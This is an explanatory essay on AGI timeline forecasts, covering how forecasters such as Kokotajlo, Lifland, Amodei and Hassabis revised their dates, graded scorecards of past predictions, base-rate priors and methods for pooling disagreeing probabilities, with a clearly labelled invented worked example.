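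The *State of AI Report* entry, "AGI 2027", breaks the publication's own rule that every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline (State of AI Report, 2026). Most of the other eight predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) do name an event. For example, one is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with the underlying model unchanged. That would be good evidence of continual learning, and it is much easier to judge than "AGI 2027".

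### Who moved earlier and who moved later

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. They include forecasts by Metaculus and by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools. The tracker's author admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

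Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Amodei, Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. People seem to have reacted to the latest few model releases, and the author felt he could already guess which way he would next revise his own forecast.

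Hassabis has shortened his forecast. jdinkla, one person's online list of predictions, records him saying "5–10 years" in March 2025 and "maybe within five years" in early 2026. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years. Amodei's predicted date moved later. A critic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had once described something like AGI as two to three years off and was still giving the same estimate 20 months later.

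The AI Futures Project has kept the most complete record of when its members expected AGI. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and each entry is a median. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group gave only how much they had changed.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
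| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

New evidence explains only part of these changes. In December 2025 the group rebuilt its model, and the new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) said in *AI Futures Model* that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had.

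The move back to earlier dates in April 2026 rested largely on data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

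### How 2034 became Kokotajlo's date for AGI

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for AGI by years. The story was still circulating in October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) said that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from 2027 to 2034.

The 2034 forecast was for superintelligence, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly reported. The AI Futures group sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than for AGI. A superintelligent system must outperform the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Voss's article also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence a few paragraphs down, which contradicts its headline.

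*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that newspapers also mistook the date for Kokotajlo's own forecast, because the group's website showed the model's results with Lifland's settings by default. The newspapers then compared the date with 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year, not its median.

A like-for-like comparison shows a much smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. In January 2026 his median for an automated coder was late 2029, about a year before his date for AGI and more than four years before 2034. The Independent did quote his own summary, "around 2030". By the time Voss's article appeared, Kokotajlo had moved both dates earlier, the automated coder to mid-2028 and AGI by about 18 months.

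*AI 2027* probably added to the confusion because it was written as a scenario, and readers can easily take the dates in a scenario for firm predictions. Scenario writers have to choose one version of every detail, even when they think each choice unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the group had thought the particular goals it gave its fictional AI systems only about 10% or 20% likely.

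*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the group's members will now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some members had assumed this and others had not thought much about it. This change also makes the group's forecasts harder to compare over time, because those made before August 2026 may rest on different assumptions from later ones.

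### Incentives and private knowledge

Company heads benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive early. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that they think will soon build AGI, and talented engineers are more likely to join it. The critic who commented on Amodei's dates also pointed out that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk promised fully self-driving cars by the end of that year or the next. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, says he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

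Sceptics have a stake in their forecasts too. A critic known for calling AI overhyped would be embarrassed to announce that AGI is two years away, and might lose readers who subscribed for the criticism. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and that company would be worth more if language models turned out to be a dead end.

A prediction is weaker evidence when the person making it has an incentive to exaggerate, because they would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader gives AGI before 2030 a 30% chance and then hears a chief executive predict it. If the executive would make that prediction with 95% probability when it is true and 80% when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 34%. If someone with nothing to gain would make it with 80% probability when it is true and 20% when it is false, the reader should raise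 the estimate to about 63%. The executive's incentive is a reason for a smaller increase, but not for lowering the estimate below 30%.

By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest is more informative. If this executive instead declined to predict AGI before 2030, which would happen 5% of the time if it was coming by then and 20% of the time if it wasn't, the reader's estimate should drop to about 10%. Amodei's switch in 2025 to a later date therefore deserved more attention than his original early date. Altman gave a milder example when he said of his goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, "We may totally fail at this goal."

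Company heads may also know more than outsiders because they see unreleased models, the results of training experiments, and how much computing power the company has ordered. OpenAI already had a more capable model than Astra while the public was still arguing about Astra. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. Some insiders do expect it, so their view must be some evidence that it will, but the group gives this little weight because many other researchers expect it later.

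Private knowledge is more useful for predicting next year's models than for predicting 2029, and even now it doesn't produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

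### Old predictions of human-level AI

In the best-known study of older forecasts, published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of the forecast, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. A date that close still interests people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

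The study's sample wasn't random, many of the predictions had not yet come due, and Armstrong and Sotala had to turn vague statements into single years. They also concluded that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and the two researchers agreed. A forecast isn't necessarily wrong because its date is conveniently distant. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, which may turn out to be right.

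A few early forecasters based their dates on the computing power of the brain. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this method has a surprisingly good record. That judgment is premature, because Moravec's first date was wrong and the other three can't be checked yet. Still, the late 2020s predictions look better now than they would have in 2010, when few researchers took such dates seriously.

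Musk's forecasts can be checked sooner. He predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and after that date passed, he made the same prediction in January 2026 for the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). He added that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2027. He may well count the first of these as correct, because in November he declared that superintelligence had arrived. His record is a good reason to give his next date little weight, but it is weak evidence about other people's forecasts.

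### Scorecards for recent forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity in their AI 2027 scenario had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the start of its rapid takeoff in January 2027 become about 32 months. The takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, instead of ending in late 2027 as in the scenario. Allowing for slower growth in computing power, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

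The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace by one of the group's curves and 66% by another, because the group's original published graph contained an error.

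The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

In August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of measures, because the graders had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench. Two predictions about society did badly. Surveys showed no sign of the expected rise in public attention to AI, and the Chinese government didn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects. One of the graders said in a reply on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had about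 caught up.

The group deserves credit for publishing predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. But the graders also wrote the scenario, and a pace of 75% over 16 months doesn't show that the scenario's later stages will happen at all. Those stages depend on AI speeding up AI research much more than it had by 2025.

The *State of AI Report* has a longer record, with 69 predictions graded since 2018. It counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, so this is a better result than it sounds. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses.

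These are also the publisher's own grades, and some are generous. The scorecard counts as a hit the prediction that someone would build a model with 10 trillion parameters, although the only evidence is that Microsoft had demonstrated training at that scale. In 2026 it counted as a hit the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would lead "a major leaderboard", because one led a single web development leaderboard. The publisher gives reasons for each verdict, so readers can dispute them.

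*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which became famous for predicting AGI by 2027. That deadline has not yet passed. Of the essay's main predictions, the scorecard marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge.

Sceptics also score their own predictions. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions with dates attached about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review.

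A high hit rate is less impressive when the prediction is that something won't happen. Someone who predicted every year from 2000 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year would be right 28 times out of 29 if it arrived in 2028, and would have given no warning. Marcus's list for 2025 covered more than AGI, and several of its predictions could have been wrong. But his hit rate can't show whether AGI will arrive in 2029.

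### Do test scores arrive early and effects late?

Many people think that AI does well on tests sooner than forecasters expect but changes the world later than they expect. There is good evidence for the first claim. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. In July 2022, Lifland admitted that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two other benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

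Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares expected and actual dates for a longer list of milestones. It counts AI as answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2022, rather than in 2026 as expected, though this is a generous judgement of the chatbots of 2022. AI could write a school history essay in the expected year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on checking found the case more ambiguous.

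The largest recent comparison fits the pattern less well. About a year in advance, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
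| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Higher |
| OSWorld, original version (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Higher |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | Lower |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Higher |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Lower |

Forecasters were about right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Of the two measures of AI's effect on the world, they underestimated revenue and overestimated the other. The revenue result is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI's effects come late. The forecasters started from an out-of-date revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure, combined with the growth they expected, would still have given a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Revenue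 actually grew almost fivefold in a year.

However, revenue is only an early sign of wider change, because a company can pay for AI systems long before they replace any of its staff or raise its output. The *State of AI Report* predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents by autumn 2026, but found no evidence that one had. Its review found that most of its misses were wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018, for example, it expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies to become part of the trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Its predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%, compared with 38% for investment and 38% for geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by 25 points.

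The forecasters who underestimated benchmark results were mostly academics and superforecasters, while those who expected large effects too early were mostly company heads and enthusiasts, so a reader can't correct every forecast in the same direction. The AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts by most standards, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

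Too few forecasts have been resolved to support a firm conclusion. The seven measures in the table come from one survey in one year, and they are not independent, because one good model can raise several scores at once. Few of the forecasts of large effects, such as mass unemployment or much faster economic growth, have reached their deadlines. Only the AGI forecasts with early dates can have failed so far, so the failures don't show whether 2029 or 2040 is a better forecast.

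Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show whose AGI dates are best either. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the scores slightly better than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still predict AGI decades apart if they disagree about how much those scores mean.

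## How to weigh forecasts that disagree

Forecasts of AGI before 2030 range from about 5% to near certainty. Averaging them makes sense only if they are about the same event, and mostly they aren't.

### The definition inside a probability

Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that by the end of 2029 AI will do most desk work as well as a typical employee, and a 10% chance that it will match the best experts at nearly all of it. Someone asks for the chance of "AGI" without saying which they mean. If the forecaster thinks both meanings are equally likely, the answer is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

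This forecaster is fairly confident about both events and unsure only about which meaning of "AGI" is intended, though the answer suggests great uncertainty about AI. If newspapers began to use the looser meaning and the forecaster came to think there was an 80% chance that it was the intended one, the answer would rise to 74% without any change in the technology.

A second forecaster might also say 50%, but have one strict definition in mind and be unsure whether AI will meet it. New research results could change this forecast a lot but would hardly change the first. Averaging the two gives 50% again, but the average doesn't describe the chance of either event.

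### A starting point from base rates

A forecast can start from how long ambitious research projects usually take, ignoring what current AI can do. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, takes this approach. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years of AI research without AGI, the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, for the next year. But it also implies that when the field began in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, though ambitious technologies hardly ever arrive that quickly.

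Davidson therefore lets the user choose the probability of success in the first year, f. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (1/f + n)

The chance of success over the next m years is m / (1/f + n + m − 1). He favours a value of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, based on the history of other technologies. His central value of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within about 300 years. With 70 failures since 1956, the chance is 1/370 for the next year and 3/372, or about 0.8%, for the next three years. The failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so 70 years without AGI is weak evidence that it won't come soon.

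Computing power may be a better unit than calendar years, because developers now increase it much faster than they did for most of the field's history. In another version, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as one trial. He treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of all the research done so far. In an ordinary field, where total research grows by 4.3% a year, that doubling takes about 16 years. If training compute doubles twice a year, each calendar year counts as between six and seven ordinary ones.

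The three years to the end of 2029 then count as about 20. The years since 1956 count as about 230, based on Davidson's figures up to 2020 and fourfold yearly growth after that. The formula gives 20 / (300 + 230 + 19), or 3.6%, more than four times the result for calendar years.

Davidson combined several versions of the model, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the model's probability of AGI before 2030 at about 6%, but some of that probability was for years that have since passed without AGI.

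A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach "useless" because no clear event counts as the first trial, so nobody can sensibly assign it a probability. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson defended a low value for this probability, f. Even the best examples of fast technological progress he could find took more than 50 years on average to reach a milestone, and the list left out many failed projects. This is a good argument against Laplace's 50%, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1/100 and 1/1000.

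The version based on computing power also depends on the exchange rate between computing power and research, which Davidson estimated from progress on a single image-recognition benchmark. With cautious assumptions about spending, a rate of one to one gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, and ten to one gives 4.4%. Those assumptions have already proved too cautious, because under them the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, and by early 2026 Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest runs at between $100 million and $1 billion.

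Both versions deliberately leave out how capable AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI, but it probably makes them too low now.

The base rate still helps us judge how much evidence a forecast needs. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, and a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Going from 4% to 30% therefore requires evidence that is about ten times as likely if AGI is coming before 2030 as if it isn't, and going from 4% to 90% requires evidence over 200 times as likely. AI that does hours of skilled work could reasonably justify a factor of ten. A factor of 200 is much harder to defend, because someone who expects AGI in the 2040s might also expect impressive systems by now.

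### Rules for pooling

Suppose three people forecast the same event at 90%, 30% and 5%. Their arithmetic mean is about 42%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of the odds, takes a few more steps:

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 9, 0.43 and 0.053.
2. Multiply the odds, which gives 0.203.
3. Take the cube root, because there are three forecasts. This gives 0.588.
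4. Convert back to a probability: 0.588 / 1.588, or 37%.

Researchers call this logarithmic pooling, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. The two results are close here, but if the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would be 40% and the pooled odds would give 14%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities. That is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% has good reasons, but a serious flaw if they are overconfident.

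The arithmetic mean is the right choice when one forecaster has the correct theory and nobody knows which. If AGI is 90% likely on one theory and almost impossible on another, a reader who finds both theories equally plausible should say about 45%. Pooling the odds would give a much lower figure, because the second theory's near-zero probability would outweigh the first theory's 90%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with the example of a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while pooling the odds gives 3.2%.

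Pooling odds works better when forecasters have each considered all the arguments and differ only in judgement. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two empirical studies in which pooling odds performed very well on real forecasts.

Some AGI forecasters think scaling is enough, and others think AGI needs a new idea. They can't both be right, but the differences within each camp are mostly matters of judgement. A reader can therefore pool the forecasts within each camp by taking the geometric mean of their odds, and then take the arithmetic mean of the two resulting probabilities. If two believers in scaling say 80% and 60%, their pooled forecast is 71%. If two sceptics say 10% and 5%, theirs is 7%. A reader with equal confidence in the two camps gets 39%, compared with 30% from pooling all four forecasts by odds.

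### When forecasters share their evidence

If forecasters have different evidence, the combined forecast should be more confident than any of their individual forecasts. Suppose two people both start from a base rate of 4% and each reaches 30%. If they read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing, so the combined forecast is still 30%. If their evidence is completely separate, a reader should multiply the odds implied by the base rate by about ten for each forecast, which gives a probability of about 82%.

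This is why tournament organisers often push a pooled forecast further from 50%, a step called extremizing. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites studies in which extremizing improved scores, but also shows that the plain geometric mean is exactly right when the forecasters repeat the same evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information forecasters share, the less anyone should extremize, and that sometimes the pooled forecast should move toward 50% instead. It also recommends including the base rate in the calculation, which is why the 82% in the example is so far above either forecast.

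AGI forecasters share most of their evidence. They read the same METR charts and see the same benchmark results within hours of a model's release. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the errors in an average of k forecasts are as large as those of this many independent forecasters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. A survey of thousands of researchers therefore precisely measures what researchers believe, but it may predict when AGI will arrive little better than a few independent opinions would.

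Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. That agreement counts for less if the people behind all three are reacting to the same charts, and the report warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but manufacturers adopted it as a target and feared falling behind if they missed it. Predictions of early AGI may similarly attract the money and researchers that bring it closer.

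### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces forecast pooling with the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models disagree. The meteorologist can learn over many storms which model to trust. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can learn this way how much weight to give each AGI forecast. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

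The best argument for trusting trend forecasts is that people who followed the trends closely have been surprised less often. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2022 Yann LeCun said no text would teach a language model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer this question with some consistency. Researchers who knew the scaling laws found GPT-4 unsurprising. Trend forecasts are also easy to check, since each new model can be compared with the trend. But they assume that progress will continue at a similar rate, although AI has gone through "winters" in which research slowed for years. A trend in one kind of task also doesn't show when a system will be able to do other kinds.

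Panels of experts and superforecasters can consider factors that charts don't show, such as regulation, public opposition and work that software can't grade. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is a good reason not to judge their usefulness from impressions or test scores alone.

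The main argument against relying on panels is that they have been slow to update their forecasts. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by 2040. AI systems have already produced proposed proofs for two of these problems. Discussion also doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

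A reader can estimate the probability of AGI before 2030 by taking the probability that AI will be able to do a measured task by then, such as a year-long software project, and multiplying it by the probability that an AI that can do this could also do most other jobs. Trends should get more weight in the first estimate, and panels in the second.

### The procedure, with illustrative numbers

The people and figures in this example are invented.

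1. Fix one definition. Here, AGI means that before 1 January 2030 some AI system can do at least 90% of desk-based tasks as well as the median professional, at no more than the human cost. Its developer need not have released it.
2. Convert each forecast to a probability under that definition. A company head who predicts AGI "in two or three years" turns out to mean 90%, under a similar definition. A trend modeller gives a 50% chance that AI will reliably complete year-long software projects by then. He gives a 55% chance that it will meet the definition if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which comes to 30%. A panel expert gives 3% under a stricter definition and 5% under this one.
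3. Adjust for known biases. The company head has a reason to exaggerate. If she doubled the logarithm of her odds, taking the square root of the odds reverses this, and 90% becomes 75%. The modeller assumed steady progress. Allowing a 20% chance of a severe slowdown, in which AGI would have only a 5% chance, lowers his 30% to 25%. The expert belongs to a group that has underestimated progress, so doubling the odds raises 5% to 9.5%.
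4. Allow for shared evidence. The company head and the modeller rely on the same benchmark results. If their errors have a correlation of one-third, they count as 1.5 forecasters, or 0.75 each. As shares of the total, the weights are 30% each for these two and 40% for the expert.
5. Pool the forecasts. The weighted average of the log-odds gives 29%.
6. Change one choice at a time and repeat the calculation.

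| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Arithmetic mean instead of pooled odds | 34% |
| Equal weights | 32% |
| No adjustment for bias | 32% |
| Expert's share of the weight cut to 20% | 39% |
| Expert's share raised to 60% | 21% |
| Stricter definition, with adjusted forecasts of 40%, 8% and 4% | 11% |
| Looser definition, with adjusted forecasts of 95%, 75% and 50% | 77% |

Changing the definition of AGI changes the result by almost 50 points, compared with up to ten for changing the weights and five for changing the pooling rule. The adjustments for bias nearly cancel out because one lowers a high forecast and another raises a low one. Correcting only the company head's forecast or only the expert's would change the result much more.

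It is also easiest to cheat when making adjustments, because enough of them can produce almost any answer. It helps to write them down before calculating the result. Some adjustments are supported by evidence. For example, people asked for a year tend to give earlier dates than people asked for a probability, so a reader can lower the probability of AGI before 2030 in a forecast that came from the first kind of question. The base rate isn't counted as a fourth forecast, because all three forecasters already know that AGI hasn't arrived.

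### Observations that should change a forecast

An observation is informative if it is much more likely when AGI is near than when it isn't. Suppose a reader starts with a 29% chance of AGI before 2030. The reader thinks AI has a 75% chance of learning a job over several months by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming before 2030, but only a 25% chance otherwise. The reader's forecast should rise to 55% if AI learns a job this way by then, and fall to 12% if it doesn't.

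Most of the indicators in the table come from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest reconsidering longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

| What to watch | Reason to raise the forecast | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects | AI finishes work of several weeks without help, at least 80% of the time | Success at 50% keeps improving while reliability stalls |
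| Unfamiliar tasks | High scores on the first attempt at new tests by independent designers | High scores only on familiar kinds of test |
| Learning during use | A model improves at a job for months and keeps its old skills | Models still need retraining to learn anything lasting |
| AI research | Independent measurements show faster progress as AI does more of the research | AI does more of the research but progress doesn't speed up |
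| Computing power | Much larger training runs bring gains on new kinds of task | Spending falls, or larger runs bring gains only on benchmarks |
| The economy | Productivity rises across many kinds of desk work | Companies try AI agents and stop using them |

The last row is weak evidence under definitions that don't require deployment. A company's announcement that it has built AGI should hardly change a forecast unless outsiders can test the system.

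Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029 gives it a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If 2027 passes without AGI and nothing else changes, that forecast should fall to 20/90, or about 22%.

### Planning for several scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of looking for the right date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, because the consequences of being unprepared would be severe. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating early AGI the same way.

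The simplest case is a measure that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as training officials who can test AI systems. Other measures make sense only on certain timelines, and the report asks governments to say which timeline they are assuming and when they will reconsider. It also recommends a different trigger for each area of policy:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before its release. A system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists.
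- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, because laboratories and skilled staff take years to build up.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments have to set up the benefit and retraining systems in advance.

Many decisions don't need a precise probability. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage should AGI arrive before 2030, it is worth paying for at any probability above 10%. Every probability in the worked example is above that threshold. If the measure costs $4 million, the threshold is 40%, and only the loosest definition gives a probability above it. The planner then has to ask which definition describes a system that could do the damage.

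This reasoning could justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that early regulation can protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

A government that plans for several scenarios still needs probabilities, because its budget is limited and it has to decide how much to spend on each one. Forecasts would help more with this if they were conditional on policy. An official can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date whether a proposed law would change that chance to 10% or 30%. The report therefore asks forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different policies.

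If the company heads are right, many of the report's recommendations would take effect too late. It advises governments to start immediately with the measures they can carry out quickly.
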